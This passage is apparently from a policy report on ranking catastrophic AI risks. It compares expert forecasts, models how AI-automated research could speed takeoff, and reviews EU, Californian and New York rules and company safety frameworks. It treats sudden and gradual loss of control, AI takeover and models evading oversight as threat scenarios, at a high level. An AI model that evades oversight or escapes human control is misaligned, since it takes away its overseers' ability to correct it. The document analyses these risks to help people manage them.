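The surveys' different death thresholds could explain nearly all of the difference between 21.5% and 1% or less. Losing a tenth of humanity means about 800 times as many deaths as the Delphi threshold. If events ten times as deadly are about 3.2 times as rare, events 800 times as deadly are about 28 times as rare, which would reduce 21.5% to roughly 0.8%. If events ten times as deadly are instead ten times as rare, the result is about 0.03%. LEAP's 0.08% lies between these two results, and its 1% is close to the first. Nobody knows which pattern AI disasters would follow, so this shows only that the two surveys could be compatible.

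LEAP's question about smaller events is a more revealing comparison because its threshold is much easier to reach. It requires only 50 deaths, compared with 1 million in the Delphi study, and the financial threshold is the same. Multiplying the experts' 62% by 25% gives roughly a 16% chance of such an event from any AI-related cause by 2031, though the product of two medians is only approximate. The Delphi panel gave several individual risks a higher chance than that, so the difference in death thresholds can't explain its higher estimates.

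The estimates probably differ partly because the Delphi experts could include accumulated losses and damage to democracy or privacy, while LEAP asked about an event. Saeri and colleagues also report means, which a few very high answers can raise, while the Institute reports medians.

The periods also differ. The Delphi study covers five years, while LEAP's longest forecasts run to 2100. Spread evenly over about 75 years, a 10% chance by 2100 would be only about 0.7% for each five-year period, well below the Delphi figures.

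It's harder to say how much the results depend on who is surveyed. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did. But the superforecasters gave the higher figure on LEAP's question about smaller events. Perhaps the two groups agree fairly well about accidents and cyberattacks, and disagree mainly about whether anything could kill a large part of humanity.

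The tournament's rewards for accuracy are probably a better reason to trust its short-term forecasts than its estimates of extinction. Rewards encourage people to be careful about questions that somebody can check within a few years, but an organiser would have to wait decades to find out who was right about the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100, and might no longer be able to pay them.

The best way to find out how much the experts really disagree would be to ask both panels the same two questions, one about a single event that kills a million people and one about $100 billion of accumulated losses. Until then, an assessor shouldn't compare a Delphi figure for one risk with a LEAP figure for another, because the risk from the Delphi study would nearly always rank higher.

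### No scores for speed

The Delphi experts rated severity, likelihood, vulnerability, responsibility and overall concern, but not speed of onset. MIT's *Severity × Likelihood Scatterplot* displays their results. Both axes come from the same spread of 100 points, so a risk that scores high on one usually scores high on the other.

LEAP's published questions don't cover speed of onset either. The dates of 2031 and 2035 are arrival times. The five-year limit in the definition of a global catastrophe only excludes disasters that kill people more slowly. An epidemic that did all its damage in six months would count the same as a four-year war. The tournament estimates that Saeri and colleagues cite are also chances of a catastrophe by a given date.

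These surveys don't score speed, so they can't be used to work out which risks have a negative reaction margin. The category "Weapons and cyberattacks" combines a blackout that could begin within hours with an epidemic that could take months to reach a million deaths. It ties on mean severity with competitive dynamics, which might build up over years. A government would need automatic defences for the blackout, stockpiles and disease surveillance for the epidemic, and laws or treaties for the race between developers.

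The five-year period may also push slow risks down the list. If people gradually lost control of their institutions over 15 years, little of the harm would appear by 2030, even if the outcome was already certain. One participant chose the loss of human agency as a top concern because they expected it to get little attention over the next five years, even though those years might offer the only real chance of preventing the worst outcomes. Participants could not express that judgement in their answers to the severity question.

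Some experts also commented on speed. One said that overreliance on AI develops silently and becomes very hard to reverse. Another worried that groups of AI agents could exploit weaknesses faster than people could intervene. Researchers could score speed in a future survey by asking how long each harm would take to go from trigger to damage, and when it would become irreversible. This survey was already long, with ratings for two scenarios, seven kinds of organisation or person and 14 sectors, so they might have to limit the extra questions to the highest-ranked risks. In the meantime, an assessor who uses the Delphi results has to split the broad categories into scenarios and estimate the speed of each.

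## Allowing for uncertainty about how fast AI will advance

The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert thought a global AI catastrophe by 2030 was about twelve times as likely with rapid AI progress as with slow progress. Faster progress could also change how much harm a catastrophe does and how long people have to respond. An assessor who doesn't know how fast AI will advance is therefore unsure about likelihood, severity and speed of onset, and a wrong assumption about the pace of progress could make all three scores wrong.

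Much of the disagreement is about takeoff speed. A fast takeoff might last months, and a slow one a decade or more.

### How AI could speed up AI research

AI companies already use AI to write code, run experiments and monitor the training of new models. If this makes their researchers more productive, better models arrive sooner, and those models make the researchers more productive still. The mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would cause an "intelligence explosion". But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that neither step in this feedback loop is automatic. A model may improve at general tasks without improving at whatever is holding research back, and more research may not produce a better model.

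Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose AI does all of a company's research, so doubling the quality of its software also doubles its workforce, and the first doubling takes 12 months. If the next doubling needs 1.5 times as much work, the larger workforce finishes it in nine months, and the one after that takes less than seven. If each doubling instead needs three times as much work as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third 27. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, express the same condition in terms of returns to software research. Progress speeds up if doubling total research effort more than doubles software quality.

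Taken literally, the accelerating case fits an infinite number of doublings into four years. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that such growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, and that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. The paper also stresses the time each round of AI improvement takes. If training a model takes three months, AI can't go through more than four successive generations a year, however good its ideas are.

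Researchers can also measure the strength of each link in the loop as an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. If AI that is 10% better raises research output by 6%, and that extra output improves AI by 3%, the next round adds 0.9% and the gains keep shrinking, for a total of about 14% including the initial 10%. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each round must add at least as much as the last. In a rough calculation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) found that the loops were not yet that strong but seemed to be strengthening.

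It may be hard to tell when AI self-improvement becomes strong enough to sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that this could happen before anyone sees progress speed up, and that progress could also be rapid for other reasons. Several companies that learn from one another's improvements could together sustain a loop that none could sustain alone.

### What could slow the loop

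Computing power, or compute, is probably the most important limit on how fast AI advances. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double the overall pace of progress. Progress comes from better software and from training on more compute. If AI speeds up only the software, software has to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If that compute and their labour matter equally, the labour has to increase by the square of the software speed-up, or four to nine times. On these assumptions, and allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra concludes that research labour has to increase roughly tenfold to double the pace of progress.

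Tasks that AI cannot do may also limit the speed-up. In an online discussion of coding at Anthropic, a commenter on an analysis by Kwa supposes that half of researchers' time originally went on work other than coding, and that faster coding cannot replace any of it. Even instant coding could then at most double their output.

Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose main argument is that AI research has diminishing returns. They find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress takes more resources than the last, and they conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research is like mathematics, where models that could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 now produce serious results through extreme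 persistence. The comparison has a weakness, because a computer can check a proof with little time or compute, whereas testing a new way to train a large model can take weeks and a great deal of compute.

### Positions on takeoff speed

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom defined a fast takeoff as one lasting minutes, hours or days, a moderate one as lasting months or years, and a slow one as lasting decades or centuries. He thought a slow takeoff was the least likely, because progress depends on how much effort goes into improving a system relative to how hard it is to improve, and a capable AI could add enormously to that effort.

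Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for an even more abrupt change. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he pointed out that human brains are only a few times as large as those of chimpanzees, yet humans went to the Moon. He argued that a modest improvement in an AI system could have similarly large effects. Paul Christiano replied in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) that evolution did not select chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, while AI companies deliberately seek useful abilities. He expected somewhat weaker systems to transform the economy before any very powerful one arrived. His "slow" takeoff would still be fast, since he defined it as one in which world output doubles in four years before it first doubles in one. At recent growth rates, a doubling takes more than 20 years.

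Tom Davidson's 2023 model gave a median of about three years between AI that could do a fifth of the world's cognitive work and AI that could do all of it. His later work with Eth focuses on what happens once AI has automated AI research.

People who disagree about whether takeoff will be "fast" may only be using different definitions. Bostrom would call a takeoff that lasts months moderate, but most policymakers would call it fast. An assessor therefore has to specify a length of time before asking anyone for a probability.

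Christiano has since become much more worried about the near future. In September 2026, he warned of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). That month, a paper whose authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic argued that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. GovAI's summary, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, explains that only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research and that copies of an AI researcher could add the equivalent of millions. It describes the evidence that this would overcome diminishing returns as preliminary.

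### Evidence from inside AI companies

Anthropic reported that AI did 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. The figure measures how much of the work AI does, and a company can automate many easy tasks without going much faster. By September, Anthropic had not found a sustained doubling in the pace of its research and development.

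METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, then published the results of an 11-week investigation. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as a year earlier. The central figure, reported in the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that the company's internal index of benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

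METR also reported seeing no significant bottlenecks to further progress. If an acceleration like this keeps building on itself, superintelligence would arrive within a year, according to Cotra's simplest extrapolation.

The estimate should be treated with caution. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficult the test questions were, the result ranged from 1.1 times the earlier rate, which is almost no change, to 2.9 times, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but the redactions prevent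 outsiders from checking the claim that AI caused most of the speed-up.

Anthropic employees who used its best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, close to the tenfold figure that Cotra calculated. But these reports came from informal polls and interviews. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report partly because it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

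OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller change. In its *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at monitoring training runs 79% of the time, but at writing code for the systems that run finished models only 25% of the time. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds that OpenAI's own capability index had risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The research group Epoch AI estimated 14 points a year for frontier models since late 2024. Going from 14 to 16.4 points a year would be an acceleration of about 17%, although the two figures cover different periods and may not be strictly comparable.

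Naam suggests in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that part of the difference may be due to Anthropic catching up with its rivals. The evidence that AI now helps with AI research is fairly strong. Whether that help keeps compounding will determine takeoff speed, and the evidence on that is much weaker.

### Time horizons and their limits

METR is best known for its chart of AI models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given chance of success, where length is the time the task takes people. On the original chart, time horizons doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, a one-hour horizon would grow to eight hours in a year and 64 hours in two.

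Most of the tasks have answers that a computer can check, and such tasks are easier for models to learn. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November 2026, includes longer and more open-ended work. When models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. This matters for takeoff because a person or an AI has to decide which research is worth doing.

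It is also unclear how long an AI's horizon would need to be for it to automate research. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an AI that could replace a company's programmers.

Naam compares the benchmark with tasks that staff actually gave to AI. At an 80% success rate, he finds a horizon of about nine minutes at Google and, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and broken tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates derived from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. At the old rate, a 33-fold increase would take only about five doublings, or 20 months, but Naam finds that the gap is widening. OpenAI warns that its staff may hand over different tasks as models improve, which could keep the success rate flat. Neither measure can settle the argument alone.

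### Current forecasts

METR's report caused some forecasters to change their minds within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. Lifland's median estimate for its arrival had been around 2030. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

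Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model gave a less than 4% chance of the acceleration they now infer from METR's figures. They list several possible reasons for the error but have not settled on one. A forecast that can move by three years in three months is a poor basis for a single date, and it could move back if Anthropic's acceleration turns out to be smaller than METR thinks.

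In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He warns against plans that work only if it arrives then or only if it doesn't. Naam thinks recent data from OpenAI and Google contradict forecasts of imminent superintelligence.

None of these forecasts gives the probability of a fast takeoff. A superhuman AI researcher could arrive in 2027 but make slow progress for years because of limited compute, or arrive in 2035 and lead to AI far beyond human ability within months. An assessor should ask forecasters separately when such a system will arrive and how fast AI will advance afterwards.

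### Likelihood

A fast takeoff leaves less time for safety research and may bring fewer warnings. If serious but survivable incidents happen once every eight months on average, there is a 47% chance that none happens during a six-month takeoff. For a five-year takeoff, the chance is below 0.1%. Warnings seem to influence developers. OpenAI's staff spent 77% more documented working time on safety and alignment in September 2026 than in January, and the growth sped up after the attack on Hugging Face.

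AI could speed up safety research too, so a developer might do several years' worth of it during a takeoff of a few months. This is the best reason to doubt that a fast takeoff must be more dangerous. But the research would help only if the developer could trust the AI doing it, and according to the summary of the September paper, people may have little or no oversight of automated AI research. Some safety work also takes a minimum amount of time, such as checking whether a system behaves well for a year.

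A slow takeoff has its own dangers, because people are exposed to risk for longer. A 5% yearly chance of catastrophe adds up to about 10% over two years, while a 1% yearly chance adds up to about 18% over 20 years. More developers may also have time to build dangerous systems. If each developer independently has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is about 3% with three developers and 26% with 30.

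These totals are probably too high if people learn from early accidents and so reduce the yearly chance. A fast takeoff also doesn't end the danger after two years unless it leaves the world with much better protection. An assessor should compare both cases over the same full period, rather than a two-year takeoff with a 20-year one.

### Severity

A small lead can become a very large one during a fast takeoff. If a company is six months ahead of its closest rival and AI then multiplies the company's pace by ten, it makes five years of ordinary progress before the rival reaches its starting point. According to the September paper's summary, such a lead could erode the checks and balances within and between countries. Even the prospect of such a lead could provoke a conflict.

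However, the lead might not last. Rivals could steal the model or learn how it works, and Lifland and colleagues think China would probably be able to steal at least the training recipe. Theft could make a single dictatorship less likely, but it could also give more people access to the same dangerous system. Turning a software lead into power over other people would also take time, because it would require obtaining money, weapons or factories.

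In a slow takeoff, the harm may come from many smaller failures. Thirty disasters that each killed 2 million people would kill as many as one that killed 60 million. Survivors could repair the damage between disasters and prevent some of the later ones, which is the main reason to rate slow takeoff as less severe. But repeated damage might instead leave a society too weak to recover, as in Kasirzadeh's accumulative route to catastrophe.

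Some harms hardly depend on takeoff speed. A contagious pathogen designed with an AI's help could spread across the world whether a more capable AI arrived ten years later or within a month. Takeoff speed could still affect how many people have access to such help and how good the available treatments are.

### Speed of onset

A fast takeoff can reduce the reaction margin. Suppose an attack takes eight days and the response takes four, with one day to detect the attack, two for officials to decide and one to act. The margin is four days. If AI makes every technical step ten times as fast but the officials still need two days, the attack takes 0.8 days and the response takes 2.2. The margin falls to minus 1.4 days, even though both sides have the same AI.

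Faster AI progress could help defenders in an epidemic. The pathogen still has to spread from person to person, so better AI might not make the outbreak much faster. If AI also helped scientists design a vaccine sooner and shortened the trials, defenders would be more likely to respond in time. The outcome depends on whether attackers or defenders have more steps that AI cannot speed up.

Another problem is that some preparations may take too long. If replacing a grid's control systems takes five years and dangerous AI arrives in two, a project started today will finish three years too late. Officials could gain time by slowing AI development, and the September paper's summary proposes a speed limit on capabilities. It also recommends developing some tools in advance, such as ways to verify an international agreement and emergency plans for cyber and biological incidents.

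A fast takeoff could also cause many problems at once. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) includes AI takeover, destructive technologies, concentration of power and the treatment of digital minds among the possible challenges. Some could wait until more capable AI can help, but others would arise early or could only be addressed early. A government that could handle one such problem every few years might struggle with five in the same year. Rating each scenario separately misses this difficulty because it treats response teams as always available.

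### Why separate averages give the wrong answer

Suppose an assessor gives fast takeoff a 20% probability. If it happens, a particular catastrophe has a 10% likelihood and would kill 100 million people. Otherwise, the catastrophe has a 2% likelihood and would kill 10 million. These figures are invented and don't yet account for any response.

The correct method calculates the expected deaths for each speed and then averages them:

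- Fast takeoff: 0.10 × 100 million = 10 million
- Slower takeoff: 0.02 × 10 million = 0.2 million
- Weighted average: (0.2 × 10 million) + (0.8 × 0.2 million) = 2.16 million

Averaging likelihood and severity separately before multiplying them underestimates expected deaths, because it ignores that the catastrophe is both more likely and more severe in a fast takeoff. The average likelihood is 3.6% and the average severity is 28 million deaths, so the product is 1.01 million, less than half the correct answer.

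The error grows when the estimate includes how much harm people could avert. If they could avert 10% of the harm in a fast takeoff and 70% in a slower one, the correct figure is about 1.85 million expected deaths. Averaging all three scores separately gives 0.42 million, less than a quarter of the correct figure.

The error can also go the other way. If the 10% likelihood belonged to the slower takeoff and the 2% likelihood to the fast one, with the severities unchanged, the correct figure would be 1.2 million, but multiplying the separate averages would give about 2.35 million. A spreadsheet with one column for likelihood and another for severity can therefore give a figure that is too high or too low, even if every entry is a correct average.

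### How the ranking changes

The next table applies the correct method to four risks over ten years, again with a 20% chance of fast takeoff. All the inputs are invented. Severity is in millions of deaths, or harm the assessor considers equally bad. The third figure in each group is the share of the harm a response would avert. The brackets show ranks.

| Risk | Slower takeoff: likelihood, severity, share averted | Expected harm | Fast takeoff: likelihood, severity, share averted | Expected harm | Weighted average |
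|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on infrastructure | 20%, 0.5, 30% | 0.07 (4) | 30%, 3, 10% | 0.81 (3) | 0.22 (4) |
| Engineered epidemic | 5%, 20, 60% | 0.40 (2) | 10%, 50, 30% | 3.50 (2) | 1.02 (3) |
| Sudden loss of control | 0.2%, 100, 50% | 0.10 (3) | 4%, 300, 10% | 10.80 (1) | 2.24 (1) |
| Gradual loss of control | 10%, 30, 50% | 1.50 (1) | 2%, 30, 20% | 0.48 (4) | 1.30 (2) |

Gradual loss of control ranks first in a slower takeoff and last in a fast one, while sudden loss of control moves from third to first. The epidemic ranks second at both speeds but third overall, because each of the other two risks is very large in one scenario. An official who saw only the overall ranking in the final column would not know that the epidemic is the only one of the three that ranks near the top at both speeds.

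Averaging the scores separately would give the wrong totals and reverse the top two risks, putting gradual loss of control first with 1.41 and sudden loss of control second with 0.78.

The 2% likelihood given to gradual loss of control in a fast takeoff is debatable. It is based on the assumption that more abrupt events would usually happen first, but a fast takeoff might instead lead companies and governments to hand decisions over to AI much sooner. If the likelihood were 20%, the weighted average for gradual loss of control would rise to 2.16, almost the same as for sudden loss of control.

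The assessor can also vary the probability of fast takeoff. With the figures in the table, gradual loss of control comes first if that probability is below about 12%, and sudden loss of control comes first if it is higher. Above about 27%, the epidemic also ranks above gradual loss of control. Someone as sceptical as Naam might therefore choose a different top priority from someone who shares Lifland's expectations. But two people who put the probability at 30% and 80% would rank all four risks in the same order, so they don't have to settle that disagreement before using the list.

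## How company frameworks and laws set priorities

AI developers don't publish rankings like the one above. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded twelve companies' plans and found that none had published likelihood and severity scores for its risk scenarios. Developers instead show their priorities by choosing which risks to track and which model abilities will trigger stricter safeguards. They set out both choices in safety frameworks, which are public policies for managing catastrophic risks. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies promised to write these frameworks, and laws in Europe and the United States now refer to them.

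### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, describes one way to meet the duties. The experts who led the drafting assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have to comply, but warned that hundreds of models could exceed the Act's threshold within a few years.

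A company that signs the code has to identify a model's risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable before putting the model on the market. If they are not, it must add safeguards and assess the risks again.

Four risks are always on the list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means using persuasion or deception to distort what large populations or powerful people believe and do. The developer must also look for other risks, such as major accidents, environmental damage and concentration of power. According to the European Commission, a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely.

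Gradual loss of control fits this scheme badly. The chapter defines loss of control as losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. In the gradual version, people might be able to switch off any single model and still be unable to manage without AI. A developer could add this as a separate risk to society or democracy, or leave it out on the grounds that the danger comes from the widespread use of ordinary AI rather than from the most advanced capabilities.

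Six further characteristics can strengthen the case for including a risk. The risk may grow with a model's capabilities or its reach, set off other risks, be hard or impossible to reverse, or allow a few people to cause disproportionate harm. The sixth is "high velocity", which the European Commission describes as harm that can materialise rapidly and potentially outpace mitigations. This is close to a negative reaction margin, because it compares the speed of the harm with the speed of the response. The chapter doesn't specify how many hours or days count as rapid.

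A fast onset can help put a risk on the list without affecting its position there, because the code requires the developer to estimate only the probability and severity of harm for each listed risk. Two risks that each have a 1% chance of killing 10,000 people could receive identical estimates, even if one would kill them within six hours of the trigger and the other over six years. A careful developer would record this difference in its scenarios, but the code doesn't require a separate score for speed.

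The European Commission accepts risk estimates expressed as a single word such as "moderate", a cell in a risk matrix, or a range of probabilities and costs in euros. Two developers could therefore both comply and still produce estimates that nobody can compare.

### Tiers, safety margins and forecasts

Developers decide whether a risk is acceptable by comparing the model with a set of tiers. The European Commission requires them to define the tiers by what a model can do, though they may add other measures, including risk estimates. The tiers must be measurable, and the current model must not yet have reached at least one of them. Developers must use tiers for the four listed risks, but can use other criteria for the rest if tiers would not be suitable.

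The developer has to justify its claim that the tiers keep each individual risk and the overall risk acceptable. The overall risk matters because many small risks can add up to a large one. However, the code leaves developers to decide how their estimates of probability and severity should affect the tiers. A developer could double its estimate of how likely an attack is without changing the tier, provided it could still justify the result.

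METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) illustrates how a developer might apply the code, though METR does not present it as a recommendation. Its August version puts a model in a dangerous tier for cyberattacks if the model succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before building such a model, the developer needs security that would stop most attackers from stealing it. Before releasing it, the developer must check the identity of customers who want its advanced hacking abilities. METR includes velocity among the characteristics for choosing additional risks, but this tier depends on task length, not on how quickly an attack would cause harm.

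The code also requires a safety margin to allow for tests that miss some of a model's abilities, improvements after testing, and safeguards that fail. Suppose a developer using METR's tier finds that its tests usually show half the true task length. It should then treat a measured four hours as eight. If task lengths double every four months and the safeguards take eight months to build, it should start building them two doublings before that point, when the tests show one hour. If it waited until the tests showed eight hours, it would start a year too late.

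A signatory must also forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The European Commission allows a range of dates or a probability distribution, and requires the developer to explain its assumptions. The forecast helps developers decide which preparations have to begin first. Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year, or sooner if a model's risks change materially. The requirement for an earlier review matters more at present, because forecasts of AI progress can change a great deal within months.

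The EU's AI Office sees the full framework, including these forecasts. Developers may publish only a summary, and the code requires one only where it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. So emergency planners outside the AI Office may not know when a developer expects its next dangerous model.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a framework. The framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it manages the risks from models it uses only internally, including the risk that a model will evade oversight. The developer must assess whether a catastrophe is possible, but the law doesn't require it to estimate the probability or rank the risks.

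A developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. This penalty could perversely favour vague commitments. A company that promises to build safeguards against the most probable and severe risks first could be fined for doing something else, while one that promises to "consider" priorities "as appropriate" would be much harder to fine.

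SB 53 also requires developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards. METR revised its example in November 2025 to cover both the Californian law and the EU code, so a developer could use a single framework for both. That framework might describe how the developer estimates probability and severity, even though SB 53 doesn't require this.

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. California's similar law normally allows 15 days, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California's deadlines take some account of speed, but a report due within 24 hours could still come too late to prevent a blackout that begins six hours after an attack. Such reports can help officials limit further damage and learn from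 an incident, but the developer or the victim would have to respond to the fastest harms before the state heard about them.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The table compares the three companies' 2025 frameworks, using the analysis in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Anthropic has since replaced its framework, and Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to change its own (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*).

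| Framework | How the company chooses risks | What triggers stricter safeguards | Use of likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | They must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and instantaneous or irremediable | A model reaches the High or Critical level of a tracked capability | Harms must be plausible, but there is no limit on their probability |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 | It maps the "most likely and consequential" threats for models that need full testing | A model reaches a capability threshold | In words only |
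| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | It covers cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and automated AI research, as well as AI that might undermine human control | A model reaches a Critical Capability Level | It refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it |

OpenAI's criteria make the clearest use of speed. One criterion requires a harm to be instantaneous or irremediable, so a slow but permanent loss of control could meet it. The requirement that a risk be measurable is probably a bigger obstacle to including slow risks, because nobody can measure a society's growing dependence on AI by testing one model. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, OpenAI doesn't specify what probability of such harm it would accept, or why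 the risks it leaves out fail its criteria.

Once a company has chosen its risks, capability thresholds in effect order them by arrival time, because the risk whose threshold a model reaches first tends to get the strictest safeguards first. OpenAI, for example, placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cyberattacks in September 2026, according to its *Path to Astra*. This order works well if the company can build each set of safeguards quickly. But suppose a model will reach the cyber threshold this year and the biological threshold next year, and the biological safeguards take two years to build. A company that dealt with the risks in order of arrival would be unprepared for the biological one, which could be deadlier.

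Competitors can also affect a company's priorities. Both OpenAI and Anthropic included clauses in these frameworks that let them compare their safeguards with other developers' practices. Under its clause, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival had already released an equally dangerous model without equivalent protection, on the reasoning that Anthropic's own model would then add little risk. This reasoning holds for the harm that one company adds, but Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) warn in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Every company could therefore give a risk lower priority even as the total danger grew.

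The third version of Anthropic's framework took effect in February 2026 and relies on regular risk reports and a published safety roadmap. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that, under this version, Anthropic would no longer halt development for lack of adequate safeguards if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A risk threshold has much less influence on a company's priorities if the company can continue development after crossing it.

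Of the twelve frameworks, only Google DeepMind's covered all four main risk areas that the assessors looked for. However, it mostly used a single critical level for each capability, which shows whether a model has become dangerous but not how dangerous it is. Google DeepMind called its levels for misaligned AI exploratory and declined to say how much of that risk it would accept.

### How the frameworks scored on prioritising risks

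In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI researchers scored each of the twelve frameworks from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria. One criterion is whether the developer prioritises severe and probable risks. For full marks, a developer would have to assign every risk scenario a probability and a severity as if there were no safeguards, publish those scores, and concentrate on the scenarios that rank highest.

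| Score for prioritising severe and probable risks | Companies |
|---|---|
| 75% | Cohere |
| 50% | Microsoft, NVIDIA |
| 25% | Anthropic, Meta, Amazon |
| 10% | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, G42, xAI |
| 0% | Magic, Naver |

Cohere got the best score, although its overall score of 8% was the lowest of the twelve. It rates the likelihood and severity of various harms from low to very high, but not for step-by-step scenarios. It also leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons and AI that acts or copies itself autonomously, because it considers the research on their likelihood immature. That is a questionable reason to exclude a possible catastrophe, since a risk could be large even if the evidence about it is weak.

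NVIDIA multiplies likelihood, severity and observability. Its formula resembles engineers' risk priority numbers, and may understate fast harms in the same way.

A company's overall score is almost no guide to how well it sets priorities, because this criterion makes up only 0.6% of the total under the assessors' weights. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could raise their scores substantially without inventing anything new.

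The assessors graded only what companies had written in their frameworks, so the scores don't account for good private methods or broken promises. For instance, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that xAI released a model without the usual accompanying safety document, although its framework committed it to sharing test results. The scores also don't measure whether the processes a company describes are any good. Two additional researchers checked the scores for consistency, but the difference between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) is still a matter of judgement.

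SaferAI's ratings of company frameworks aren't fully independent. It helped write G42's framework, which came third overall, and the criteria come from a proposal that several of the assessors had written. However, it published its reasons for all 780 scores, so companies and outsiders can challenge them.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

All three companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that require more safeguards or a halt. The alternative is a risk threshold, a limit on the probability of a stated amount of harm. Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. A regulator or company decides how much risk is acceptable, maps how a model could cause the harm, and then works out which level of ability would take the risk over the limit.

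Suppose a regulator decides that a model may add at most 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack. In the earlier example of ten attempts a year, that chance was about 1% without AI, and it reaches 2% when the model doubles each attempt's chance of success. The capability threshold should therefore be no higher than the level at which a model doubles that chance, and the developer has to find the test score that corresponds to it.

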